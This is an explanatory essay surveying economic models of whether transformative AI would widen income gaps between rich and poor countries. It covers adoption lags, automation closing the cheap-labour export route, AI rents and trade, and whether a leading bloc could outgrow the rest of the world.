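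Many economists expect a much smaller boost. Latham-Proença's follow-up, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026, signed Rafael Proenca), cites the economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas, who think 4% to 5% growth is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. With a boost of two to three percentage points, a ten-year delay yields an income ratio of 1.2 to 1.35. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) describes an even lower estimate by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti. They think that the tasks AI can't do will hold back the rest and that output might be only 4% higher by 2040, in which case the delay would hardly matter.

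By contrast, simulations in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* still produce explosive growth when the economy is close to full automation, even with nervous investors and workers who can't move to other tasks. So most of the disagreement is about whether and how soon the economy gets close to full automation.

Latham-Proença replies to the sceptics that people who believed in AI have a better record over the past five years than people who didn't. That is a fair point about what AI can do, but it's weaker evidence about growth, because most of that record concerns models' abilities, and the economists Karger and colleagues surveyed mostly disagreed about what very capable AI would do to the economy.

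Björkegren and colleagues ask the same question with a different model. In half of their scenarios, AI widens the income gap between rich and poor countries by at least 40%, according to the Czech newspaper e15 in *Nerovnost není chudoba* ("Inequality is not poverty"). A 40% wider gap is serious, but much smaller than a fivefold one.

### What a year of delay costs

Coefficient Giving makes grants, so the essay also estimates the value of shortening the delay. On the central settings, the income that 5.4 billion people lose over the 25 years has a present value of about $1.2 quadrillion, or 11 years of current world output.

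A dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so he also measures the loss in proportional terms. Coefficient Giving values a 1% rise in one person's income for one year at $500, and a life saved at $3.3 million. By these conventions, the ten-year delay is as bad as losing 1.86 billion lives. Cutting it to nine years would be worth about as much as saving 115 million. (These are conversions from income into lives, and aren't forecasts of how many people would die.)

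The total loss falls by nearly two-thirds if machines take over only half of the remaining human tasks, and by 60% if the frontier takes 30 years to automate instead of 15. Both scenarios are plausible, and he warns in his note that the central estimate is too sensitive to its assumptions to take literally.

The value of speeding up adoption by a year also depends on when his calculation ends, which is year 25. The first five years of delay account for 60% of the loss from a ten-year delay. Lengthening the delay from ten years to 20 eventually makes the income gap five times as large, but it adds less than a quarter to the counted loss because most of the additional loss happens after year 25.

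One of Latham-Proença's sensitivity tests is misleading. If the frontier automates in five years and the lag stays at ten, the loss rises by almost half. But if the takeoff is shorter because machine costs fall faster, the lag shrinks too. In his formula, costs that fall three times as fast cut the lag to about three years and four months, and the final ratio to 1.7. He acknowledges that a fast takeoff and a long lag are hard to reconcile. AI could automate America in five years and then take another ten to reach Mali only if Mali had some obstacle that cheaper machines don't remove.

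### Plateau, fade, singularity or convergence

After year 25, the outcome depends on what happens to the boost. Latham-Proença describes four possibilities.

In the plateau, growth stays high everywhere and the gap caused by the delay stays at about five. This requires only that the boost lasts and nothing else changes. The late countries never catch up because in the model they end up growing only as fast as they would have without the delay.

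Economists usually expect countries with little capital to grow faster because capital has diminishing returns, but full automation eliminates those diminishing returns. When returns diminish, a farm's first tractor raises its harvest much more than its fifth, so new investment pays best where machines are scarce. Under full automation, one more machine adds as much output in a country that has millions as in a country that has a few. A country with a fifth of the machines then has a fifth of the output and grows no faster than the others.

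If people remain necessary for some tasks, returns still diminish, so lagging regions still tend to catch up. Latham-Proença leaves this out, since he holds the final boost constant even when automation is partial. Partial automation would therefore make the gap both smaller and less likely to last.

In the fade, AI's boost is temporary. Suppose it ends in year 30 on the early path and in year 40 on the late path. During those ten years, the late countries grow much faster than they would have if they had automated at once, so the ratio falls from 4.95 to 2.2 in year 35 and to one in year 40. This requires only that the late countries receive the entire boost.

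The fade seems much more likely than the plateau in the long run. A century of 18% growth would multiply output by about 66 million, and it's hard to see how one planet could supply the energy and materials. If growth must eventually slow, a delay alone can't produce a permanent gap, but it can produce one that lasts for decades. Latham-Proença points out that the losses during those decades still matter. His estimate covers only losses within the 25 years, so it would be just as large if the gap closed afterward.

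In the singularity scenario, the boost keeps growing and so does the gap. If the boost rose from 16 percentage points to 32, the income ratio produced by a ten-year delay would rise from about five to about 25. Latham-Proença declines to predict what this would mean for people. Everyone might have so much that income differences stopped mattering, or those ahead might use their lead to dominate permanently. He cites Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who wrote in 2021 that a society's rulers and ideologies could plausibly be locked in for billions of years.

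In the convergence outcome, the late countries grow faster than the frontier while growth is still high. To close a fivefold gap within 20 years, they would have to grow eight percentage points faster than the frontier every year. Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas, which a poor country can copy for free, rather than machines, which it has to buy. He considers convergence the best outcome but wouldn't count on it.

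Ideas and machines are harder to separate than that, because a robot's software and the design of its motors are ideas too. His model has machine costs fall at the same rate in every country, which assumes that such ideas spread instantly. If a poor country could build robots from free designs, its cost disadvantage would shrink to whatever extra it paid for parts, power and finance. If the companies that owned the designs charged it more than they charged others, the disadvantage would grow.

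### Followers that never finish

Rasmus Andersen, who writes the *AGI Growth Atlas*, objected after reading a draft that a fixed lag is too optimistic a reading of history. Many countries never completed the path the leaders took, even decades later. Two generations on, large parts of the world still lack full access to electricity or make poor use of computers. World Bank figures reported by Infobae fit his account. Between 1870 and 1990, income per person rose by about 775% in the United States and by only 60% in countries such as Chad and Ethiopia. Andersen also thinks automation may stop poor countries from catching up by exporting goods made with cheap labour, as a few have done.

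Latham-Proença accepts most of this. He calls his assumption of a fixed lag probably too optimistic, and says that war, bad infrastructure or weak institutions could leave poor countries permanently less automated. He kept the assumption for simplicity and argues that a lower ceiling on automation in those countries would only strengthen his main point.

Automating only partly would make the outlook for poor countries worse and also change whether the gap closes. Suppose the frontier automates everything, while the late countries stop when machines have taken over half of the remaining human tasks. Their boost is then 5.7 points instead of 16. The ratio never settles at five, and after year 25 it doubles about every seven years for as long as the boosts last. If both boosts end after 30 years, the late countries finish nearly nine times poorer than if they had automated fully and at once,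 and they stay that much poorer unless they find a new source of growth.

Speeding up adoption by a year does little about this. If how far a country eventually automates matters most, the most valuable reforms may be slow ones, such as building a reliable grid, even if they don't bring the first robots any sooner. The history of electricity makes Andersen's version hard to dismiss, but it doesn't establish that the same countries would stop at the same point again. South Korea was also once a follower that hadn't finished electrifying, and it later finished.

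### Trade, faster copying and robots that don't arrive

Latham-Proença leaves trade out of the model. Some readers think trade would help poor countries catch up, because a richer frontier would buy more from everyone. He agrees, but thinks the effect would be too small to close much of the gap. If robots can do physical work, factories at the frontier will undercut those elsewhere, and he sees no reason why Ethiopia's garment industry would do better in such a world than it does today. He expects demand to grow mainly for minerals, energy and tourism.

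Minerals could matter more to the countries that have them than he allows. If robots need copper, and the frontier builds 18% more robots every year, a copper exporter might share in the boom before it automates anything. How much its people gained would depend on who owned the mine, and a country without valuable minerals would not gain this way. Ownership is also decisive in the trade model in *What will AI do to global inequality*, where AI narrows the wage gap between rich and poor countries but widens the income gap, because rich countries own most of the AI.

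AI might also shorten the lag by supplying expertise that poor countries lack, such as chemical engineering in Nigeria. The World Bank thinks that with AI, developing countries could make a century's progress in a decade, provided they quickly fix their shortages of power, connectivity and skills, according to The Straits Times' *AI offers ‘lifeline’ for emerging economies, World Bank says*. In *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, a podcast host who interviewed the director of the Bank's report notes that the steam engine took around 80 years to reach the developing world, electricity 40 and the internet 20, and that AI is spreading faster.

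Latham-Proença replies that AI advice is a reason for hope but isn't strong enough to overcome his four barriers. He gives no estimate, but his formula partly supports him. If AI engineers cut a country's disadvantage from tenfold to fivefold, and costs halve every three years, the lag shrinks from ten years to seven and the final ratio falls from 4.95 to about three. That is an enormous benefit, but it still leaves a large gap. To remove the lag, AI would have to make machines as worthwhile in Lilongwe as in Seattle, which seems unlikely as long as workers in Lilongwe are so much cheaper.

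The figures for steam and the internet don't refute him, because they show when a technology arrived in a country, whereas his lag is about how much of the country's production uses it.

Poor countries might also automate sooner than rich ones because they regulate less. Unions and professional bodies in rich countries could keep AI out of many jobs for years. Latham-Proença finds this plausible but expects competition between America, China and Europe to limit regulation. If it didn't, he thinks the Gulf states or Russia would be better placed to benefit than the poorest countries.

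He concedes most to the objection that AI might automate desk work and little else. In that case, the frontier would get a modest boost that soon faded, and he says his argument would become "much less important". Poor countries could specialise in physical work for export, since they have many young workers. He offers no evidence in the essay that robots will be good enough to prevent this, but says he will write about them later.

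AI might automate only desk work for a while. The World Bank estimates that generative AI puts 14.2% of jobs at risk in rich countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, according to The Straits Times. The Bank treats the lower figure as good news because fewer people would lose their jobs. By Latham-Proença's reasoning, it would mean that AI has less work to speed up in those countries. He writes in *How to accelerate catch-up growth* that the Democratic Republic of the Congo lacks roads, trucks, medicines and houses, and would still be very poor even if AI gave it huge law and consulting industries.

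But AI can help with physical work before robots can do it. The economist Tyler Cowen criticises Björkegren and colleagues for assuming that AI will make African legal services far cheaper but do nothing for farming. According to e15, which reports his objection, AI already helps provide better rain forecasts, irrigation control and hardier crops. A Congolese farmer who plants at the right time gets a larger harvest without owning a robot, and the forecast can reach her phone the same day it reaches a farmer in Iowa.

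## Whether automation closes the route by which poor countries catch up

Most countries that have caught up with rich ones since 1950 began by selling goods made with cheap labour. If machines become cheaper than even the worst-paid workers, countries such as Malawi will need another way to grow, and economists disagree about whether one exists.

### How cheap labour made countries richer

Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that it was best suited to growing rice. Its leaders noticed that nobody had ever become rich by growing rice, and they built up manufacturing instead. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, tell this story and regard exports of manufactured goods as the one development strategy that has worked extremely well over the past 50 years. Daron Acemoglu went further in Axios' *Robots could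 hobble developing countries* (2017), claiming that every fast-growing country of the previous seven decades had used cheap labour to undercut foreign factories. (Botswana, which grew fast by selling diamonds, is an exception.)

A worker in a poor country produces little partly because she has few machines and partly because nobody nearby knows how to run a modern factory. A foreign clothing company can give her a sewing machine, teach its methods to local managers and sell the shirts at the world price, while paying her a small fraction of an Italian wage. The profits pay for more machines, and the exports earn the foreign currency to import them. As factories compete for workers, wages rise and the country moves on to products that are harder to make.

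Investors have a reason to come because capital has diminishing returns. Suppose that a third of output goes to the owners of machines and buildings, and that a poor country has a tenth as much of this capital per worker as a rich one but is otherwise identical. By the standard formula, it produces nearly half as much per worker as the rich country, and one more machine adds 4.6 times as much output there. (Real poor countries are much poorer than this because they lack more than capital, so the attraction for investors is smaller too.)

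### What full automation would take away

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by the economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, argues that full automation would slow or end catch-up growth. By their account, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest for about 75 years because they had plenty of workers who lacked equipment and know-how. Once robots can do everything those workers do, importing equipment no longer makes them more productive.

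Returns to capital would also stop diminishing, as in Latham-Proença's plateau, so investors would have no reason to prefer the poor country. In the example above, the poor country would immediately produce only a tenth as much per person as the rich one, instead of nearly half. As a first approximation, Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay in proportion to the capital per person they started with.

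A poor country could still catch up by saving more. If machines returned 20% a year and all income came from them, a rich country that reinvested half its income would grow at 10%, and a poor country that reinvested four-fifths would grow at 16%. The poor country would close a tenfold income gap in about 43 years. But it is hard to reinvest four-fifths of a small income, and Trammell and Patel point out that the rich have usually saved a larger share than the poor and earned higher returns.

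Factories might move to poor countries anyway. At present a factory needs workers who can use its equipment, whereas a robot factory could operate almost anywhere, including the Malian desert. Fast growth would also make it easier for owners to shift capital between countries. If an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and puts all new investment into one of them, that country will have twice as much as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

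That would help Mali attract factories, for instance by offering low taxes, but it would also make those factories hard to tax, because their owners could threaten to build the next ones in Niger. Mali's GDP might then catch up with other countries' while the income went to shareholders abroad.

Countries with valuable natural resources could do better. American companies are building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil, not its workers. But natural resources earn only about 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, and foreigners own about half of South Africa's resources. Trammell and Patel think that even if the poorest countries owned every mine and oil well on Earth, their share of world income probably wouldn't exceed 5% for a long time. A 5% share would still more than double sub-Saharan Africa's income relative to everyone else's, since the region now has only about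 2% of world income.

All of this depends on machines being able to replace nearly all human work, which they have never come close to doing. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies found that capital is a poor substitute for labour, at least in the United States. Trammell and Patel cite the review and accept its finding, and they make no claim about when this will change. Until it does, people who do the necessary work that machines can't do become more valuable as machines multiply.

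The last jobs to be automated may have to be done in person. If they are nursing, childcare and plumbing in Seattle, a Malawian can't do them from Lilongwe. Labour could then remain scarce and expensive in rich countries without giving poor countries anything new to export. Migration would matter much more in that case than if the scarce work were sewing shirts.

### How a small step in automation can hurt

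Cheap labour could lose much of its value long before machines can do everything. Korinek and Stiglitz consider a poor country that has workers and no capital, and exports simple manufactured goods. Rich countries combine these goods with their own capital to make the things that everyone consumes. Economists call the price of a country's exports relative to its imports its terms of trade. Here the terms of trade are simply the worker's wage, which is:

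wage = (1 − α) × k^α

In this formula, k is the amount of capital per worker in the world, and α is the share of tasks that capital does. Automation raises α. This pushes the wage up by making the world more productive, but also pushes it down by leaving fewer tasks for workers.

The scale of k is set so that the new technology is worth using once k exceeds one. If k is two, raising α from 0.33 to 0.43 increases world output by 7% and cuts wages by 9%. The poor country's income comes from wages, so it also falls by 9%. If k is ten, the same change increases output by 26% and raises wages by 7%. Automation therefore harms a labour-exporting country most when it is barely worth adopting. For example, a robot that sews shirts for a cent less than a Bangladeshi worker replaces her but hardly lowers the price of shirts.

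Korinek and Stiglitz worry most about countries that sell textiles to buy food. If the price of textiles falls far enough, factory workers may no longer earn enough to eat.

Workers' losses could be temporary, because more productive machines encourage people to build more of them. Korinek and Stiglitz show that wages must eventually rise above their original level if labour is the only input that nobody can produce more of and investors require the same return as before. But if land or minerals are also scarce, their owners may take more than the total gain, leaving workers permanently worse off. If machines replace workers completely, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources.

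A large shift of income toward natural resources would greatly benefit Zambia, which has copper, and badly hurt Bangladesh, whose main resource is labor. Such a shift is hard to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's 5% figure, though they also expect resources to take nearly all income eventually, once robots and solar panels cover the planet. Zambia's gain would depend on AI not finding a substitute for copper. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that AI may reduce demand for some natural resources, and that oil exporters in particular might lose the income they use to buy food.

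They also worry about access to knowledge, because exporting taught South Korean firms how foreign firms worked, but much of the knowledge about AI belongs to private companies. They wrote this in 2021, before people could ask chatbots for advice on running a textile mill. AI might now supply the know-how that used to come with a factory, even as it removes the reason for building the factory in a poor country. Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz (2022), in *Technological Progress and Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using AI in farming and services in place of the old export strategy, but these sectors would also have to earn foreign currency, which local services such as haircuts don't.

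### Two countries, one with higher wages

Cristian Alonso, Andrew Berg and three other economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put numbers on a similar argument. In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?*, they model a rich country and a poor one with access to the same robots, a word they use for AI and related machines of every kind. The only difference is total factor productivity, which is how much a country gets out of a given quantity of workers and machines. The poor country's is about a fifth of the rich one's, which makes its income per person 15 times lower. (The numbers here come from the working paper of 2020. The version published in 2022 has the same main conclusions.)

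Higher productivity raises wages, which makes robots more worthwhile. The number of robots per worker in the rich country, relative to the poor one, equals the wage ratio raised to the power σ, which measures how readily firms switch from workers to robots when workers become more expensive. If wages are ten times as high in the rich country, it has ten times as many robots per worker when σ is one, and 1,000 times as many when σ is three.

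The economists then double the productivity of robots in both countries, but the poor country has so few robots that it hardly benefits. They report that with a σ of three, output per person in the rich country eventually rises by 39%. The other figures below are derived from their equations and settings.

| σ | Rise in rich country's output | Rise in poor country's output | Income ratio afterwards |
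|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 15 |
| 2 | 15% | 1% | 17 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.2% | 21 |

The result depends heavily on σ. The economists found that across 43 countries in 2010, a country with 10% higher wages had about 17% more industrial robots per worker. This suggests a σ of about 1.65, which would make the divergence from one doubling quite small. The estimate is only a rough guide, because high-wage countries also have more car factories, which use many robots, and industrial robots aren't much like AI systems.

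They stop after one doubling. If robots went on improving, the same equations imply that the rich country would eventually be able to grow without limit on machines alone, and that the poor country would reach that point nearly four doublings later. At three years per doubling, this is a delay of about 11 years, close to the ten in Latham-Proença's adoption model. The two models are built differently, but in both, the poor country lags because its low wages make machines less worthwhile.

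The delay is finite only if the poor country's savings stay at home. If people can invest abroad, the poor country might never reach that point, because a robot would always earn its owner less there than in the rich country. This depends on why the poor country is less productive. Bad roads and power cuts hold back robots as well as people, but bad management might not if AI can do the managing. Trammell and Patel, who expect robot factories to work equally well almost anywhere, implicitly assume that most of the disadvantage disappears when robots replace human workers.

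### Which losses last

In the IMF model, better robots make investment in the rich country so attractive that savers in the poor country send their money there. When σ is three, the poor country's output falls for a while, and its wages fall further and for longer than in the rich country. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Widen the Gap Between Rich and Poor Nations* (2020) describes this fall in output as transitional. It ends once enough capital has built up to raise wages again.

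The poor country's savers gain from this because they earn returns on robots abroad, and the country eventually consumes more than it produces. If the government stopped capital from leaving, it would prevent most of the fall in output but lose nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption. The model gives each country a single household, so it leaves out inequality within countries. In a real poor country, the people with money to invest in American robots are rarely the people whose wages fall.

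Output recovers, but the wider income ratio does not narrow on its own. A poor country that ends up 0.2% richer while the rich one becomes 39% richer has lost nothing in absolute terms, but it would have to raise its own productivity to return to the old ratio.

The poor country can also become permanently poorer in absolute terms, but this requires further assumptions. The economists add a second kind of worker and a second good. About 30% of workers in the rich country are skilled, and 2% in the poor one. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more useful. The poor country specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour, such as T-shirts. Better robots make that good cheaper, so the poor country receives less for its exports and has less reason to invest in producing them. If robots are close enough substitutes for unskilled workers, its output ends up lower than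 before the robots improved.

The poor country's output is therefore permanently lower only if robots are good substitutes for unskilled workers in particular, the country keeps exporting what those workers make, and it doesn't train many more skilled workers. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* notes in a footnote that the price effect would reverse if robots replaced skilled workers instead.

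### If AI replaces the accountants first

That other case is the basis of the North–South trade model in which AI narrows the wage gap but widens the income gap. The model uses the Heckscher–Ohlin theory, in which countries export goods that rely heavily on the resources they have in relative abundance. Most skilled workers are in the North and most unskilled workers are in the South. Under the theory's strict assumptions, free trade equalizes wages across countries for workers with the same skills, so the North is richer only because a larger share of its people are skilled and skilled work pays better.

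AI then does more and more skilled work, while people still have to pick coffee and sew shirts. Skilled labour becomes abundant, so its price falls. Unskilled labour becomes more valuable because there is much more AI for it to work with. In the limit, accountants earn no more than garment workers, and average wages in the North and South are equal.

But much of the money that accountants used to earn becomes AI rents, the income that owners of models, chips and data centres receive beyond what it costs to supply them. The model assumes that the North owns 80% of these rents and the South 20%. About four-fifths of people live in the South, so rents per person are 16 times as high in the North. In the main results, this difference outweighs the convergence in wages, so the South falls further behind even as it becomes richer. It would have to own about two-thirds of the rents to stop the gap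 from widening.

The two-thirds figure is probably too high in practice. If the South owned two-thirds of the rents, each Southerner would receive half as much as each Northerner. That would leave the gap unchanged only if the North started out no more than about twice as rich. The real gap is much larger, partly because skills explain only about half of it. If Northerners started out ten times as rich, the South would have about 29% of world income, and owning 29% of the rents would keep the gap from widening even if rents became the only income anyone had. But the South currently owns a low single-digit percentage of AI capital, far below either figure.

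The IMF and North–South models predict different effects on wages because the machines in them replace different workers. Automating sewing lowers the price of Bangladesh's exports, while automating accounting makes its imports cheaper. The IMF model also lets anyone buy a share of the robots with their savings, and the robots earn only an ordinary return. In the North–South model, ownership is fixed in advance and AI can earn far more than it costs.

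Both could be right at different times. AI already writes and calculates much better than it sews, so skilled wages might fall first, and unskilled wages after robots improve. A garment worker in Dhaka might then gain from AI in the 2030s and lose her job to it in the 2040s. By Trammell and Patel's reasoning, Bangladesh's later income would depend on how much capital it owned when the robots arrived, so it would do better to spend its earlier gains on shares in robot companies than on more shirt factories.

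Skilled and unskilled work do not divide neatly between rich and poor countries. India and the Philippines sell call-centre work, bookkeeping and software to rich countries, and would lose export income if AI did this work more cheaply. The wage convergence in the North–South model is more plausible for Ethiopia, which exports coffee, than for either of them.

### What late adopters gain from trade

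In *AI Meets Trade*, a study from the OECD and Harvard, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2026) examine the effects over the next ten years of AI that helps people with their work, not full automation. Drawing on experiments on tasks such as coding and customer service, they assume that AI improves performance on a suitable task by 30%. They estimate how many such tasks each industry has and how fast firms in each country will adopt AI, then feed the results into a model of world trade.

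In their central scenario, AI adds between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per person, depending on the country. The United States is near the top of that range, along with countries that have large finance and business services sectors, such as Switzerland and Britain, and countries well prepared to adopt AI, such as South Korea and Israel. After ten years, AI would make a country at the top of the range nearly 10% richer and one at the bottom 1% richer, widening the ratio between their incomes by about 9%. An income ratio of 25 would become about 27, a much smaller change than the fivefold gap in Latham-Proença's central case.

 

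Late adopters benefit even before they use AI, because imports from countries that use it become cheaper. In the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD, foreign productivity accounts for up to half of the total gain. But a country that doesn't adopt AI also has to compete with cheaper exports from countries that do. Filippucci and colleagues modelled this by assuming that one country at a time makes no use of AI while every other country does. The non-adopter still gains modestly overall, because cheaper imports outweigh its lost export revenue. Countries that export services such as finance, where AI raises productivity most, lose the most competitiveness.

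Importing might also teach firms to use AI themselves. If this effect is strong, it could triple the productivity gains in some Latin American countries, though that assumes much more learning than earlier research on innovation has found.

The study covers the OECD and the G20, so it has no estimate for Malawi. In *The Global Impact of AI*, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) expect AI's effects on growth to keep differing between richer and poorer countries, even if low-income countries become better prepared for AI and get better access to it.

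### Whether competition would pass the gains to users

Filippucci and colleagues also assume that AI companies compete hard enough to pass productivity gains on to their customers. If the companies do, prices fall close to the cost of running the models, and AI rents fall towards zero. In the North–South model, this would remove the only thing that widens the income gap, while wages would still converge.

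Korinek and Stiglitz expect the opposite, because digital technologies tend to produce a few dominant firms that serve the whole world from a few rich countries. Even a moderate profit margin could do damage. In *Burning the Bridge*, Levy Yeyati (2026) studies what happens when firms in a country like Brazil replace local staff with AI agents from abroad. An accounting firm in São Paulo can serve more clients this way, but part of what those clients pay leaves the country.

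His thresholds apply when wages have already fallen as low as people will accept, so that displaced workers stay out of paid work. Suppose a Brazilian firm pays a worker $100 to do a task. If the firm sells only within Brazil, replacing more workers with agents reduces the country's output, net of payments for the agents, unless an agent does the task for less than about $15. For an exporter, the limit is about $66, because lower costs help it sell more abroad and earn the currency to pay for the agents. A supplier that can bargain for more than 15% of the saving will therefore charge local service firms above the first limit, even if its agents cost nothing to run.

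Brazilians might still consume more, since cheaper agents also make local services cheaper. And if displaced accountants find other jobs, the thresholds don't apply. But Levy Yeyati adds that early competition may not last. Once a country has few accountants left, going back to human work becomes expensive, and the supplier can raise its price when the contract is renewed.

Competition can reduce rents, but it does not remove the ordinary returns to capital on which the argument from full automation relies. Even in a perfectly competitive market, a data centre that cost $10 billion has to earn a return for its investors. The IMF model assumes perfect competition and no rents, and the income ratio still rises from 15 to 21. Trammell and Patel's conclusion requires only that capital earns ordinary returns and that labour no longer earns much.

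### Evidence that would separate the models

The price of shirts relative to accounting, legal work and software would help show which workers AI is replacing. If shirts become relatively cheaper and unskilled wages fall behind skilled ones worldwide, the IMF model is the better guide. If shirts become relatively more expensive and accountants' wages fall towards those of garment workers, the North–South model is the better guide. Economists would have to allow for other causes of these changes, such as a bad cotton harvest.

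The best indicator for the full-automation argument is the share of income that goes to capital in the most automated economies. In rich countries, this share has historically stayed between 20% and 40%, according to Trammell and Patel. If it rises far above that range and returns on capital stay high as machines multiply, labour is ceasing to be a bottleneck. If it stays in that range despite very capable AI, cheap workers should still attract investment.

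Ownership and prices affect the size of the gap. Large, lasting profit margins at AI companies would count against the reply from competition, as would agents that cost nearly as much as the people they replace. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, recommend monitoring whether AI mainly helps skilled workers and capable firms or makes it cheaper for a much wider range of businesses to adopt new technology. Only the second would give a country with few skilled workers a new way to catch up.

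The most direct evidence will come from where clothing companies open new factories and how many people they hire. If they keep choosing places like Dhaka and Addis Ababa, and keep hiring thousands of people there, the old route is still open.

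## Whether a leading bloc could outgrow the rest of the world

In Latham-Proença's central case, growth at the frontier settles at 18% a year, and the gap caused by late automation eventually stops widening. In an August 2025 post for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether, if growth kept speeding up instead, the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of the world's output through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. This would be another way to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and it would leave rich countries such as Germany and Japan behind, as well as poor ones such as Mali.

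Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. If they are right, his argument never gets started.

### A lead that widens by itself

Today a company can use its profits to buy more machines but not to create more workers, so there is little point in building factories that nobody can staff. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could invest its output in more labour, which would produce more output to invest. This loop alone would make the economy grow at a fast but steady rate. But some of the new labour would be AI researchers and engineers, whose inventions would make the next machines cheaper or better. Growth could then become superexponential, with each doubling of output taking less time than the one before.

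Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is a country's initial output, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant shared by all countries. A country's growth rate is k times its current output, so a country with half the output grows half as fast. When k × Y0 × t reaches one, the formula divides by zero and output becomes infinite.

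In the equation, output is proportional to one divided by the number of years left until that date. An economy with ten years left doubles its output in five years, doubles it again in two and a half, and so on. A follower two years behind always has two more years left than the leader. When the leader has ten years left, the follower has 12, so the leader's output is 1.2 times the follower's.

| Time the leader has left | Leader's growth rate (per year) | Output ratio with a two-year lag |
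|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 20% | 1.4 |
| 1 year | 100% | 3 |
| 1 month | 1,200% | 25 |

If the leader had kept growing at 10%, the ratio would have stayed at 1.2.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the formula can hold only for a limited time. Suppose the leader's output hits a ceiling one month before the formula would make it infinite, when it is 25 times the follower's. The follower keeps growing, which narrows the gap to 13 times after a year and closes it after two.

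For the leader to produce nearly all of the world's output, growth has to become very fast before it reaches a limit. Davidson imagines a leader whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's while both grow at 3% a year, which puts the leader about 14 years ahead. If it is still 14 years ahead when both economies double every two years, it will produce 128 times as much as its rival. He thinks doubling times of a few weeks may eventually be possible.

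Whether a lead widens by itself depends on how growth changes as machines accumulate. Suppose the number of new machines built each year is proportional to the existing number raised to a power α. If α is above one, growth speeds up, as in Davidson's formula, where α is two. If α is exactly one, growth is steady, and if it is even slightly lower, growth eventually slows. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* calls such conditions "knife-edge" and dismisses explosive growth forecasts, including Davidson's, as a trivial consequence of them.

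The follower's prospects depend on α too. If α is one and output doubles every year, a leader two years ahead has four times the follower's output for as long as that growth lasts. If α is 0.9, a leader growing at 50% a year might have 2.9 times the output of a follower two years behind, but 80 years later its growth will have slowed to 10% and the ratio will have fallen to 1.2. "Knife-edge" fairly describes steady growth, which requires α to be exactly one. Davidson's argument only needs α to be above one, but nobody knows whether it would be. Better technology raises α, while scarce materials and increasingly difficult research lower it.

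Oddly, the formula also makes size matter more than wealth, because growth depends on a country's total output. India produces several times as much as Switzerland, so under the formula it would grow faster, even though the Swiss are far richer per person. In reality Switzerland would trade with its neighbours, and trade is the first thing Davidson adds.

### From the largest country to a determined bloc

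Countries that trade extensively grow together, because each can use what the others make. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it stopped trading while everyone had similar AI, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. So a country or bloc needs more than half of world output, not just the largest share, to be sure of outgrowing everyone else.

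Davidson doubts that America could reach half of world output by striking hard bargains with other countries one at a time, because America, with only a quarter of the world economy, would be the one to fall behind if the talks failed. He thinks a lead in AI might get it there instead. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to about 70%. The same relative growth would raise China's share from 20% to two-thirds. The comparison is loose, since Britain took four centuries and never came near producing half of the world's output. Its share has since fallen to about 3%.

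America could also form a bloc. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5% of world output, a narrow majority that the bloc would lose if Australia left.

Such a narrow majority would also take a long time to matter. In Davidson's formula, a bloc that has 51% of output and grows at 3% a year is only about 16 months ahead of the other 49%. Its output would be 2.4 times theirs a year before the formula has it becoming infinite, and 17 times theirs a month before. If growth hit a limit earlier, the bloc would have the larger economy, but the others would still matter.

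No country is self-sufficient, either. The most advanced chips require machines from ASML, a Dutch company, and essential steps in chipmaking take place in several other countries. Davidson accepts that cutting off trade would be costly, but thinks a leader might do it anyway. If a country has 60% of world output and a complete break in trade cuts every country's output by two-thirds, it still has 60% and can outgrow the rest. If its output then doubles every year, it returns to its earlier level in 19 months. The leader could also cut its ties gradually, or use the threat of a break to negotiate trade on terms that preserve its lead.

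Cutting off trade works less well if it hurts the leader more than others. If the leader lost four-fifths of its output and everyone else lost half, its share of world output would fall from 60% to 37.5%. At today's 3% growth, it would take about 37 years to recover from a threefold fall in output, so a government would be foolish to cut off trade before very fast growth had begun.

Kokotajlo suggested in the comments on the post that a company with the only superintelligence could buy ASML, steal its data or lure away its suppliers. Davidson replied that much of ASML's knowledge is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection. He added that ASML could also wait six months and make a deal with whoever was second.

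Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Others can copy what a leader has to invent, and he expects a lot of copying, partly because American AI would be working in foreign factories. Customers can train their own models on the outputs of a model they rent, and foreign engineers would almost certainly take apart any robot sold worldwide.

To stop this, the American government would have to block many sales its companies wanted to make. A company that sells robots to Brazil receives the full price but bears only part of the loss if Brazilians learn to make robots themselves and America's share of future output falls. So companies maximising profits, and even a government maximising national income over the next few years, would allow far too much trade for a country trying to outgrow the rest of the world.

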